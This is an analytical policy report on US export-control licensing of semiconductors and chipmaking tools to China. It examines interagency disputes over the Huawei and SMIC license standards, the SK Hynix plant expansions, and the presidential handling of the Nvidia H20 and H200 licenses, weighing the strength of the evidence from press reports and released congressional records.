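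No single explanation fits all the evidence. Staff losses are the most likely reason for slow licenses for exports to allies, since the administration has no obvious wish to block those exports. For China, reports of licenses waiting at final approval suggest that the bureau's leaders are causing the delay, but those reports come from anonymous officials and from companies that want faster approvals.

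The dates on which each application moved from one step to the next would largely show what causes the delays. If staff losses are the cause, applications should wait longest before an officer picks them up, and delays should be worst in the offices that lost the most people. If the leaders' sign-off is the cause, the longest wait should come after the departments have agreed. Deliberate restriction would also produce a long wait at that stage, but mainly for exports to China and to particular buyers, while routine licenses for Canada went through.

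BIS must already have most of these dates, since STELA shows applicants when an application changes status. H.R. 8289, a House bill summarized on Congress Docket, would require Commerce to send two congressional committees quarterly counts of applications at each stage, along with median processing times by country and type of item. The counts would separate licenses that only an officer had signed off on from those that had also been countersigned. A large number awaiting countersignature would show that the delay came after the licensing officers had finished. Congress would also need to see the instructions given by the officers' superiors to find out whether those superiors were overloaded or did not want the sales.

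## License standards: the Huawei and SMIC disputes

By January 2021, about 150 applications to supply Huawei had stalled because the departments could not agree. Most of the disagreements were about which goods US policy should still allow Huawei to buy.

Vague license standards cause disputes like this. When the EAR leave officials to judge each sale, a department can press for the policy it prefers with each application, and it may win a later case after losing earlier ones. It also has a reason to contest small sales, because one ruling can affect how the committees treat similar applications later.

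### How one ruling affects the next

A license ruling formally covers only the sale described in the application, but reviewers look up earlier licenses when a similar case comes in. Defense officials discovered this way that BIS had dropped agreed conditions. Rulings by the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP) probably influence later cases the most, since one of its purposes is to guide the Operating Committee on similar cases. If ACEP approved a sale of camera chips to Huawei over Defense's objection and another company then applied to sell Huawei similar chips, the Defense reviewer would have to show why the second sale was different or persuade an appointee to reopen a question the department had already lost.

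Mi-Yong Kim, the former Operating Committee chair, wrote in the Bass, Berry & Sims article that some disputed cases set precedents, while the committees reviewed others individually. She did not say how officials chose between the two. Reviewing a case individually presumably makes it easier to settle, because the losing department concedes one sale rather than the whole policy, but it leaves the next reviewer without guidance.

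Precedents also help exporters much less than a published rule would, because a company can't see how the committees ruled on its competitors' applications. Even Kim, who had left the chair only four months earlier, wrote in October 2021 that it was "very difficult to guess" how the committees would rule on a number of cases involving Huawei, SMIC and military buyers.

### Huawei: which products count as 5G

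Until Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies did not need a license to sell it lower-level technology. Kim wrote that the new rules set no clear parameters for which of these sales to approve, and BIS allowed some and refused others.

In August 2020 BIS made two changes that greatly increased the number of disputes. The first extended the license requirement to goods made abroad with American software or production tools and destined for Huawei. Kim estimated that this covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of commercial products that had not needed a US license before. A Japanese company could now need a US license to sell Huawei memory chips it made in Japan.

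The second change was a new standard, under which BIS would probably reject products with 5G capabilities and review less sophisticated technology case by case. The standard is clear for a 5G modem, which BIS would refuse, and for a part that only works in older phones. It is much less clear for a flash memory chip, which doesn't send or receive radio signals but which a 5G phone needs to work. If "5G capability" means that the part itself handles 5G signals, the memory chip gets case-by-case review. If it means that Huawei can use the part in a 5G product, BIS would probably refuse the chip, along with most other parts in a modern phone.

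Before these changes, only a few cases involving companies on the Entity List had reached the Operating Committee or ACEP. Kim wrote that both then had to handle "a massive number." The 150 stalled Huawei applications alone equaled about 40 percent of the 380 cases of all kinds that the Operating Committee received in fiscal year 2019.

### The January 2021 settlement

The first Trump administration tried to settle the question in its last three weeks. Reuters' *EXCLUSIVE Trump admin slams China's Huawei, halting shipments from Intel, others* reported that senior officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy held about half a dozen meetings, starting on January 4, 2021. They wrote detailed guidance on which technologies were capable of 5G, then applied it to the 150 stalled applications and decided to deny the vast majority. They also revoked eight licenses BIS had already granted to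 four companies, for consistency with the new denials.

The 150 applications covered goods and technology worth $120 billion. Applications for another $280 billion had not been processed, and Reuters' source thought BIS was now more likely to deny them. These amounts are weak evidence of actual trade because companies usually apply for everything they hope to ship over four years, tend to estimate high, and don't need a purchase order to apply.

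BIS carried out most of the decisions by sending intent-to-deny letters, which become final after 45 days unless BIS changes its mind. The Semiconductor Industry Association told its members about the letters on January 15. A letter sent that day would have become final on about March 1, nearly six weeks after President Biden took office. The outgoing officials therefore couldn't complete the denials before they left, and the new administration could have withdrawn any letter before the deadline.

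The evidence for the letters is good, because Reuters saw the association's email, which described a "significant number" of intended denials and at least one revocation. Two sources said one of the revoked licenses belonged to the Japanese flash memory maker Kioxia. The account of the meetings is weaker, since the number of meetings, the guidance on 5G and the count of 150 all seem to come from one anonymous person. Commerce said only that it worked with other agencies to apply licensing policies consistently.

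It is also unclear which body made the decisions. These may have been ACEP meetings, since the same four departments vote on ACEP and its members are senior political appointees. But Reuters did not name a committee or report any votes, and the officials could have agreed on the guidance informally. Reuters also did not report which departments had opposed the sales during the "many months" that companies had been waiting.

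Reuters reported that some of the pressure for denials came from inside Commerce. Corey Stewart, a political appointee hired for two months at the end of the administration, wanted to push through hard-line policies on China. This differs from the usual picture of Commerce defending exports against Defense, although one short-term appointee may not have spoken for the department.

The eight revocations show that a new precedent can undo older decisions. Steve Coonen, the former Defense official, had complained that one approval for China leads to the next. In this case, officials wrote a stricter standard for new applications and also applied it to existing licenses. Exporters could not have predicted this, because the guidance came from closed meetings and the published rule had not changed.

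### The 2024 revocations

Sales to Huawei continued after the January 2021 decisions. Huawei and SMIC received most of the licenses that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List. Intel said in September 2020 that it held licenses for certain products, and it still had permission to supply Huawei in 2024.

That year BIS revoked licenses held by Intel and Qualcomm, according to *Qualcomm and Intel can't sell chips to Huawei anymore, report claims*, an article based on a Reuters report. Commerce confirmed that it had "revoked certain licenses for exports to Huawei" but did not name the companies. The revocations reportedly took effect immediately. According to the article, losing these suppliers would likely stop Huawei from making more of the MateBook X Pro laptops it had recently announced.

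If BIS did revoke licenses for laptop processors, it had probably gone beyond the August 2020 standard. Under that standard, an ordinary laptop chip would have qualified for case-by-case review because it is not a 5G product. BIS could still have refused a license after that review, but 5G capability no longer seems to have determined the outcome.

Nobody has said publicly who made the 2024 decision, or whether the four departments met beforehand as they did before the 2021 revocations. BIS may not have needed the other departments' agreement, because it can revoke a license without notice and the published dispute process begins with a license application.

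### SMIC and the words "uniquely required"

Commerce put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List on December 18, 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military industry. The listing required sellers to get a license before supplying SMIC or ten related companies with anything subject to the EAR.

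Under the rule, BIS would presume denial for items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes," including extreme ultraviolet technology, and review all other items case by case. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means a more advanced one. The rule defined advanced nodes as 10 nanometers and below. A senior Commerce official told reporters the same day that the policy was case-by-case review for nodes above 10 nanometers, according to Export Compliance Daily (2020).

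Most chipmaking machines can be used at more than one node. Suppose an American company wants to sell SMIC an etching machine that works for both 28-nanometer and 7-nanometer chips, and SMIC says it will use the machine at 28 nanometers. The official's explanation doesn't settle this case, because the machine can be used for chips on both sides of the line.

On a narrow reading, an item is "uniquely required" for advanced chips only if it can't be used to make older ones. The etching machine can be used to make older chips, so it would get case-by-case review. SMIC's promise to use it at 28 nanometers would then matter a great deal, and the departments could approve the sale on the condition that SMIC uses the machine only for that.

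On a broad reading, officials would presume denial for any machine that can help make 7-nanometer chips. SMIC's promise would count for much less, because the company could move the machine to another production line or change what the line makes.

The narrow reading fits the text better, because "uniquely" would add nothing if the broad reading were correct. The rule also applied a simple presumption of denial to 60 of the other companies it listed that day, so officials knew how to write a blanket standard and chose not to write one for SMIC. But the broad reading better fits the stated purpose of keeping key technology from supporting China's military modernization, because SMIC could use the etching machine to make a 7-nanometer military chip whether or not the machine also worked at 28 nanometers.

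Lawyers and exporters seem to have followed the text. The law firm Orrick, in *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), expected exporters to have little chance of getting licenses for items that met the "uniquely required" definition, and case-by-case review for the rest. Verdict reported that SMIC was still acquiring chipmaking equipment, and that exporters relied on the fact that different machines can make circuits of various sizes.

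### How much the narrow reading let through

Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio criticized the wording. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC*, they cited public comments by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to argue that SMIC could reuse tools from older chip generations for nearly 95 percent of what it needed to make advanced chips. By that estimate, if SMIC needed 100 machines for a 7-nanometer line, license applications for only about five would face a presumption of denial.

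The 95 percent figure is less damning than it sounds because it counts tools but doesn't measure how important each one is. A production line needs all of its machines, so denying the other 5 percent is enough to stop it if those tools are impossible to replace. Commerce presumably had this in mind when it named extreme ultraviolet technology, which prints the finest patterns on a chip.

But SMIC did not need extreme ultraviolet machines to be a serious competitor. In a March 2021 letter that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published, the two lawmakers also pointed out that the Dutch company ASML would keep selling SMIC deep ultraviolet machines through that year. These machines use an older printing method, and the lawmakers called them vital for mass-producing advanced chips. The machines are an example of a tool that can make chips both above and below the 10-nanometer line, although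 the letter doesn't show that these Dutch sales needed a US license.

SMIC later made 7-nanometer chips. Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters that, as of 2026, it was the only Chinese company that could. This is evidence that denying only the most specialized tools did not keep SMIC above 10 nanometers. But the narrow reading may not have been responsible, because SMIC already owned many machines before December 2020 and could buy others from companies outside the United States.

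### Which departments wanted what

A year after the listing, Defense proposed closing the loophole, and some Commerce officials tried to block the proposal, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report, carried by The Hindu. *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close* (Leonard and King, 2021), a Bloomberg article, describes one version that would have replaced "uniquely required" with "capable for use." The new wording would have covered machines that can also make less advanced chips, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the main American toolmakers, could have lost much of their business with SMIC.

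Leonard and King also reported a disagreement about whether the United States should act alone. Defense and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, wanted it to. Commerce wanted to bring in other countries first because it worried that Tokyo Electron in Japan and rivals in South Korea and Taiwan would otherwise take sales from American companies. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, argued that a US control is "not effective" if China can get the same equipment from an American ally. Neither report gave the position of State or Energy.

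These reports cover efforts to change the rule and don't show how any department interpreted the existing wording in a particular license case. Still, Defense's proposal for new wording suggests that the narrow reading had prevailed in the committees, since Defense would otherwise have had little reason to propose it. It also suggests that Defense had followed the advice officials on the losing side regularly received, to get the rule changed.

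That advice was hard to carry out because changing an existing Entity List entry requires a unanimous vote of the list's interdepartmental committee. Commerce had a vote, so it could block the change. The National Security Council therefore planned a meeting of the departments' deputy heads for December 16, 2021. The government was still undecided the next day, according to a Reuters headline that Rubio and McCaul (2022) cited in a letter to Commerce.

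In February 2022, senators Bill Hagerty and Tom Cotton wrote to Raimondo that they were "disheartened" by reports that her department was blocking tighter controls (Euronews, 2022). Rubio and McCaul were still asking for the change on March 17. Meanwhile, SMIC's suppliers kept applying under the old wording, and officials had to decide each application individually because their superiors had not settled the policy.

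### From the machine to the factory

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a different test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Officials would consider the factory that was going to use a machine, not only what the machine could do. Earlier that year, Commerce had imposed similar restrictions on Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA through "is informed" letters. BIS rewrote the factory test in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

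BIS now normally presumes denial for anything that will help make chips at an advanced Chinese-owned factory, so it no longer matters that SMIC could also use the etching machine to make 28-nanometer chips. This policy doesn't cover steps such as packaging and testing, as long as they don't change the chip's technology level.

The departments can still disagree under the new test. BIS considers an application case by case if a foreign-made product does the same job and needs no license under these rules. This exception resembles Commerce's argument about Tokyo Electron in 2021. An American toolmaker can cite a Japanese machine to avoid the presumption of denial, and Defense can reply that the machine is not equivalent. Their disagreement is then about how the two machines perform, which they can check.

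In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and extended its reach over tools made abroad (Morrison Foerster, 2024). On the same day, its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) replaced the license standard for SMIC itself. BIS now presumes denial for every item going to the parent company, except items for making 200-millimeter wafers at a factory built for that size. Chipmakers generally use these smaller wafers for older products. The interdepartmental committee needed a unanimous vote to make this change, which means Commerce had come to support it.

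The table shows how each test would apply to the etching machine if SMIC said it wanted the machine for 28-nanometer production.

| Test | What officials have to establish | Starting point for the license |
|---|---|---|
| "Uniquely required," read narrowly (December 2020) | Whether the machine is useful only at 10 nanometers or below | Case-by-case review |
| "Capable for use" (proposed in December 2021) | Whether the machine can work at 10 nanometers or below | Presumption of denial |
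| Factory test (October 2022) | Whether the factory makes advanced chips | Presumption of denial if it does, unless an exception applies. If it doesn't, the standard in SMIC's Entity List entry still applies. |
| Revised SMIC entry (December 2024) | Which SMIC company is buying, and for what size of wafer | Presumption of denial for the parent company, since 28-nanometer production normally uses 300-millimeter wafers |

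The December 2024 rule sets different license standards for different SMIC subsidiaries. BIS presumes denial for the Beijing subsidiary without stating an exception, but allows case-by-case review in some circumstances for seven others, including one in Shanghai. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained that BIS applied its restrictions inconsistently across factories. Tom's Hardware noted that the Beijing subsidiary, which faces the stricter standard, makes chips at 28 nanometers and above. A seller and a reviewing department could now disagree about which subsidiary will use a machine.

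### Hua Hong: which factories are advanced

A test based on factories only works if officials know what each factory makes, which can be hard to establish. Huali, the contract manufacturing business of China's second-largest chipmaker, Hua Hong, says on its website that its Fab 6 factory in Shanghai uses 28- and 22-nanometer technology. But Freifeld reported that Huali had begun developing 7-nanometer chips there in 2025, with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Officials therefore faced the same problem with factories that they had faced with machines, since one factory might work at both 28 and 7 nanometers.

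In April 2026 Commerce settled the issue by sending letters that told at least a handful of companies, reportedly including Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, to halt certain shipments to Fab 6 and to a second Hua Hong factory that people familiar with the matter believed was under construction. One of these people said the suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales.

Sellers already needed a license for chipmaking equipment if they didn't know whether a Chinese factory made advanced chips. The letters mattered most for a seller that thought it knew, because they replaced its judgment about the factory with Commerce's. A letter is quicker than debating the point in each license case, but the reviewing departments have no formal right to dispute it. Freifeld's sources did not say whether Commerce had consulted those departments or who at Commerce made the decision.

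Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the letters an overdue first step but warned that they would have little effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Freifeld noted that under the second Trump administration the restrictions in such letters have not always become regulations, so a company that receives no letter may not know how Commerce views a factory covered by another company's letter.

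### Samsung and SK Hynix

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American tools. Commerce initially waived its new October 2022 restrictions for them. In 2023 it expanded SK Hynix's status as a "validated end-user," which let suppliers ship approved equipment to the company's Chinese factories without a license for each shipment.

In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end these standing authorizations for foreign-owned chip factories in China. GovConExec's *BIS Ends Export Loophole Allowing Semiconductor Tech Shipments to China Without License* reported that the companies had 120 days to apply for licenses. Kessler, the head of BIS, said the old arrangement had put American companies at a disadvantage, since no American-owned factory had qualified for it. BIS would license equipment to keep existing factories running but not to expand them. The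 authorizations ended at the close of 2025, and annual licenses with quantity limits replaced them.

The announcement is hard to reconcile with the EAR. Companies from partner countries, including South Korea, get a presumption of approval for their factories in China, and the published standard does not distinguish between running a factory and expanding it. An application from SK Hynix therefore starts with a presumption of approval under the rules, but BIS has separately announced a policy against expansion.

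SK Hynix is now disputing what counts as an "expansion." It wants to install American equipment in an empty cleanroom, the dust-free space where chipmaking machines operate, at its second plant in Dalian. The company argues that this is not an expansion because it would not build a new factory, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. Officials appear to regard it as an expansion or upgrade because the plant would produce more chips. Both are ordinary uses of the word, but Kessler's policy seems to be about output, and by that measure the new machines would clearly expand the plant.

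Maintaining a factory may be just as hard to distinguish from upgrading it, because replacing a worn-out machine with a current model can improve a production line even when the stated purpose is maintenance. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported in August that Samsung and SK Hynix were spending more on equipment and upgrading existing production lines in China. That doesn't show that BIS had licensed any upgrades, since the companies may have used equipment that needed no new US license.

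The Dalian case is also tied to a US investment. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip plants in New York and says it needs revenue from Dalian to help pay for them. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story from November 4, reported that company executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler seemed enthusiastic about the New York plan at first, but in late October Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China to upgrade or expand capacity. Commerce had not formally denied a license.

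BIS approved equipment for SK Hynix's existing operations for 2026 and was negotiating a separate license for 2027 with the company. The Treasury Department would also have to waive restrictions on investment in China before SK Hynix could buy the tools, and Treasury was waiting to see what Commerce did.

AsiaOne's account mentions Commerce, Treasury and the White House, but not Defense, State or Energy. Those three departments may have taken part without the sources saying so, or they may have had nothing to review yet, because the company had been drafting and redrafting its applications with Commerce. BIS has no duty to refer an application that it has not yet registered, so Commerce and the company could settle the most important terms before the other departments see them. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on US-China relations, said nothing would go forward "without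 a green light from the White House."

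## Decisions by the president and political appointees: the H20 and H200 licenses

Under Clinton's 1995 order, the president is the last person to decide a disputed license. By the time a dissenting secretary's letter reaches him, the departments have studied the sale and voted on it twice. The Trump administration reversed this sequence for Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. It told the company that it could sell them to China, and the departments received the applications afterward.

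Announcing the outcome first is probably lawful. ECRA gives the president the power to control exports, and the commerce secretary exercises it on his behalf, in consultation with Defense, State and Energy. The 1995 order is only a president's instruction to his departments, so a later president can change it. But BIS still has to issue a license after the announcement, and officials are supposed to apply the published license standard until BIS changes it.

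When the president has already promised a sale, the reviewing departments mainly lose the threat of an appeal. A Defense reviewer who wants to block the sale needs an appointee to sign the appeal, and the president can fire that appointee. If the appeal goes all the way up, the president decides it. Defense therefore has little bargaining power over whether the sale happens, but it has more over matters the president left open, such as which companies may buy, how many chips they get and what they must agree to.

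### The H20: a promise before the application

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the performance limits that BIS set in October 2023, so at first it could ship the chip to China without a license. Nvidia disclosed to investors that the government told it on April 9, 2025, that it now needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It imposed the requirement by notifying the company directly, so Defense, State and Energy had no application to review and no formal right to object.

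The government reversed course in July. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House, and on July 14 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licenses. The departments can't have made recommendations on those applications by then, because Nvidia was only just filing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Under the EAR, reviewers are supposed to consider whether a chip would upset the military balance in a region, and access to magnets is irrelevant to that question, though the trade may still be sensible.

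Reuters reported on August 1 that BIS still hadn't issued any licenses despite the assurance. Huang met Trump again on August 6, and BIS began issuing licenses two days later, according to the Financial Times. If Nvidia filed on July 14, the first licenses took 25 days. The departments have up to 30 days to respond after a referral, so either they all responded early or BIS didn't wait for them. The press accounts focused on Huang, Trump and Commerce, so it is hard to tell which happened.

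The sequence suggests that BIS was waiting for the president's approval to issue the licenses, rather than for the departments to agree. It isn't proof, because BIS was slow with almost everything that summer.

Trump then said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the licensed sales, and that he had first asked for 20 percent. In effect, the president had negotiated a license condition himself. The condition was odd because ECRA bars Commerce from charging a fee for considering an application, and because the payment does not address the risks that Defense, State and Energy look for.

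### The H200: referral after the announcement

By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200's total processing performance is nearly seven times that of the H20. In December 2025 the EAR still set a presumption of denial for licenses to sell it to China. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China" (as quoted by Inquisitr) if the US government received 25 percent of the sales.

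Later that month Commerce referred applications to State, Energy and Defense, five people told Reuters in a story carried by Hong Kong's The Standard. One of them, an administration official, said the review would be thorough and "not some perfunctory box we are checking." According to the story, the final decision rested with Trump, but under the 1995 order the president decides only cases that a department appeals to him. If nobody appeals, the decision stays with BIS or whichever committee last ruled.

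Chris McGuire, who had worked on chip controls at the Biden White House, said he couldn't fathom how the four departments could "certify" that the sales were in the national security interest, but the rules didn't require them to. A department has to give legal reasons only when it objects, and its silence counts as consent. A Defense official who thought the sales unwise but wanted to avoid a fight with the White House could let the 30 days pass.

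In December, an official who wanted to object to the sale could still cite the regulations' presumption of denial, which Trump's announcement had not changed. Anyone who favored the sale had to explain why this case overcame the presumption.

That advantage lasted about five weeks. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) described an application Nvidia filed on December 19 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent. If BIS registered it that day and took the full nine days to refer it, the departments' recommendations were due by January 27. On January 15, 12 days before that deadline, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new standard presumably applied to applications already under review, since the rule let a company promise its certifications at filing and supply them before export.

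### What the January rule required

BIS published the rule in the Federal Register (2026) and put it into effect the same day, without a comment period. The departments could not appeal it, because the 1995 order allows appeals of license decisions but not of rules.

To qualify, a chip needs a total processing performance under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Based on the makers' specifications, Nvidia's H200 has a performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800, and AMD's MI325X has about 20,900 and 6,000. BIS seems to have set the limits just above the AMD chip's figures.

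The seller must also certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and that it will not use factory capacity for China that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for the United States. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States since that model went on sale.

Other certifications concern the buyer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for a military user and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. It must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Such a buyer may not pass models trained on the chips to users it hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

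An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, or a sample of it, before it leaves. The lab checks that the chips perform as the application describes, but not where they are going.

The easier standard covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States to qualify. This makes the testing possible and lets the government collect its share, which AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) describes as a 25 percent tariff on H200s that pass through the country on the way to China. The rule itself doesn't mention this charge.

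Under the rule, "BIS and reviewing agencies" decide each application. Trump had decided to allow H200 sales to China, but Defense, State and Energy could still dispute each buyer's security, list of remote users and quantity. For example, a department could object that Tencent's procedures for screening its cloud customers were too weak without contradicting the president.

### The holdup at State

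State seems to have used this. In early February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Commerce had finished its analysis but that the State Department was pushing for tougher restrictions on how Chinese buyers could use the chips. Chinese customers were holding off on orders until they knew the terms. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had criticized the loose wording of the SMIC rule when he was a senator.

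It isn't clear what procedure State was using. Its 30 days to review an application referred in December would have run out in January. A pause for missing information could have extended the deadline, or State could have objected in time and taken the case to the Operating Committee. Commerce may also have chosen to wait, since it would be awkward to issue such a prominent license over the objections of the secretary of state, who was also the national security adviser.

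Lutnick told senators in February that Commerce had worked out the license terms with State and that Nvidia would have to accept them. He was defending the sales to Congress, which gave him a reason to emphasize State's role, and he did not say which terms came from State.

By May, the United States had cleared about 10 companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips, according to the Reuters story *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia later said the review and licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes."

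So the holdup delayed the sales and probably changed their terms, but it did not stop them. It is less clear whether it reduced the quantities. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, about a third of the 445,000 H200s Nvidia had sought for Tencent in a single December application. State may have insisted on a smaller number, Commerce may have reduced it on its own, or the cap in the January rule may have forced the cut. Under that cap, Nvidia would have had to ship at least 890,000 H200s to American customers to send 445,000 to Tencent, even if it sent none to anyone else in China.

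The delay may have mattered more than the license conditions, because the longer Nvidia waited, the more time the Chinese government had to change its mind about letting the chips in.

### The released records

The quantities are public because Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish the records of November 19. The committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), accompanied them. According to J News Network, a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, lists applications for 3,444,160 chips, of which BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications. The average approved application covered about 42,000 chips.

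The table shows the buyers that the committee singled out. The dates when the Pentagon added them to its list of alleged Chinese military companies come from the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가*.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of approved chips | Joined the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | June 2026 |
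| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | June 2026 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% | – |

McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to companies the Pentagon links to the military, and he questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. However, the 30 percent figure counts chips that BIS approved rather than chips shipped. It also includes three companies that the Pentagon added to its list after May. When BIS made these decisions, Tencent was the only one of these companies on the list, and it accounted for 17 percent of the chips.

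Defense had publicly labeled Tencent a Chinese military company more than a year before Commerce's summary showed 150,000 chips approved for it. The two departments didn't contradict each other in law, because the Pentagon's list doesn't restrict exports. The January rule bars sales to a "military end user," which the EAR defines separately, and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting that definition. A Defense reviewer therefore couldn't defeat the Tencent application just by citing the list. The reviewer would have had to show that Tencent met the EAR definition or find another ground for denial in the Commerce rules.

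BIS kept approving buyers after May, when the totals end. In July, Ferreira (2026) reported in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* that ZTE, a Chinese telecom equipment maker, could now buy the chip. ZTE had benefited from a presidential decision before. In April 2018, Commerce cut it off from American suppliers for breaking the terms of an earlier sanctions settlement. Within weeks, Trump wrote publicly that he had told Commerce to help get ZTE back into business. In June, Commerce agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion penalty and new controls on the company. That case involved an enforcement order rather than a license, but there too the president decided first and Commerce then worked out the terms.

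### Does one in four mean real scrutiny?

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, viewed the records favorably, telling CNBC that officials had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be "approving everything they got willy nilly," according to Inquisitr. BIS told CNBC that it consults several agencies on its decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. Commerce said the January rule added significant security requirements. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the same records showed approval "with little scrutiny."

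Rasgon's inference is weaker than it looks because the January rule's cap could have produced much of the gap even if no one had reviewed individual buyers. Companies could lawfully ship all 3.4 million chips only if American customers had already received about 6.9 million of the same models. Sellers also tend to request more than they expect to ship, as the Huawei applications showed. And because the figure counts chips rather than applications, it would be the same whether BIS approved every application at a quarter of the requested size or rejected three out of four large buyers.

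The records don't support Meeks's reading much better. Large cuts in quantity limit what Chinese companies can do with the chips, whatever the reason for the cuts, and five months is a long time to spend on applications that the president had publicly welcomed. The most damaging evidence concerns whether officials looked carefully at who would handle the chips, which can't be determined from the totals.

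### New Matrix and Maginfra

Nvidia's applications named the companies that would use the chips and others that would build them into servers or install the equipment. Three of these others were Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. The committee described them as possible smuggling fronts, based on public reports. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies."

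The reports came mainly from The New York Times. In November 2026 it found that both firms' offices were empty and that both firms had ties to businesses sanctioned on national security grounds, according to CNBC's account in Inquisitr. The administration had approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into AI computers. According to AiSeek's summary of the Times story, New Matrix was 17 months old and its website listed no staff, job openings or history. That would make it only about six months old when Trump announced the H200 sales.

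None of this proves that either company smuggled anything. A new firm can rent an office before it hires people, and the reporting doesn't include how many chips New Matrix was to handle. Neither company answered CNBC's questions. Mast said only that it would be a tremendous concern "if" BIS had approved sales to these firms.

The January rule has a gap. Most of its checks apply to the ultimate buyer, which must have security guards, screening procedures and a list of remote users. For everyone else in the deal, the rule mostly checks whether they are already on a restricted list or are military users, and a company formed in 2025 is unlikely to be on any list. Suppose Alibaba orders 10,000 chips through a small assembler. The chips reach the assembler first, and Alibaba's guards and customer screening, however good, can't stop some of them from disappearing there.

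The committee said Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every one of their applications. These ratings were the sellers' opinions, not findings by BIS. The bureau is supposed to form its own view, since the EAR require it to consider how reliable each party is. It has risk reports on foreign parties for this purpose, but Defense and Energy reviewers told GAO they had trouble getting them. The other departments may therefore not have seen a report on New Matrix even if BIS had one, and nobody outside BIS was well placed to notice if it had none.

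A pre-license check would have helped, because an American official who visited the empty office in Beijing would have learned most of what the Times found.

### Kessler's reported overrides

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published the day the committee released its records, gave a different account of how some of the approvals came about. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had pressed his staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

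This is consistent with the earlier reports that Kessler slowed licensing by insisting on a say over nearly every application, because an official with that much control can both delay a sonar export to Latin America and push through a chip export to Tencent.

But the word of two anonymous people is weak evidence for such a serious charge, and they spoke while Nvidia's business in China was being fiercely criticized in Washington and officials had reason to blame one another. Their phrase "in recent months" also seems to refer to the summer and fall of 2026, and the committee's records end on May 11, so the records may not include any of the licenses in question.

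If the report is right, whether Kessler broke the rules depends on what happened to the objections, and the lack of an appeal does not settle it.

| What happened to the department's objection | Could BIS issue the license? |
|---|---|
| It came after the 30-day deadline, or without the legal reasons | Yes. The rules treat the department as having no objection. |
| The department withdrew it | Yes, if no other department objected. |
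| The Operating Committee chair heard the case and approved the sale, and no department appealed within five days | Yes. The chair's ruling is final. |
| BIS never sent the case to the Operating Committee | No. The order and the EAR both send disagreements there first. |

In the third case, the other departments could have appealed but did not. They may have agreed with the chair in the end, or their appointees may not have wanted to sign an appeal against a policy the president had announced, and the rules don't distinguish between these reasons.

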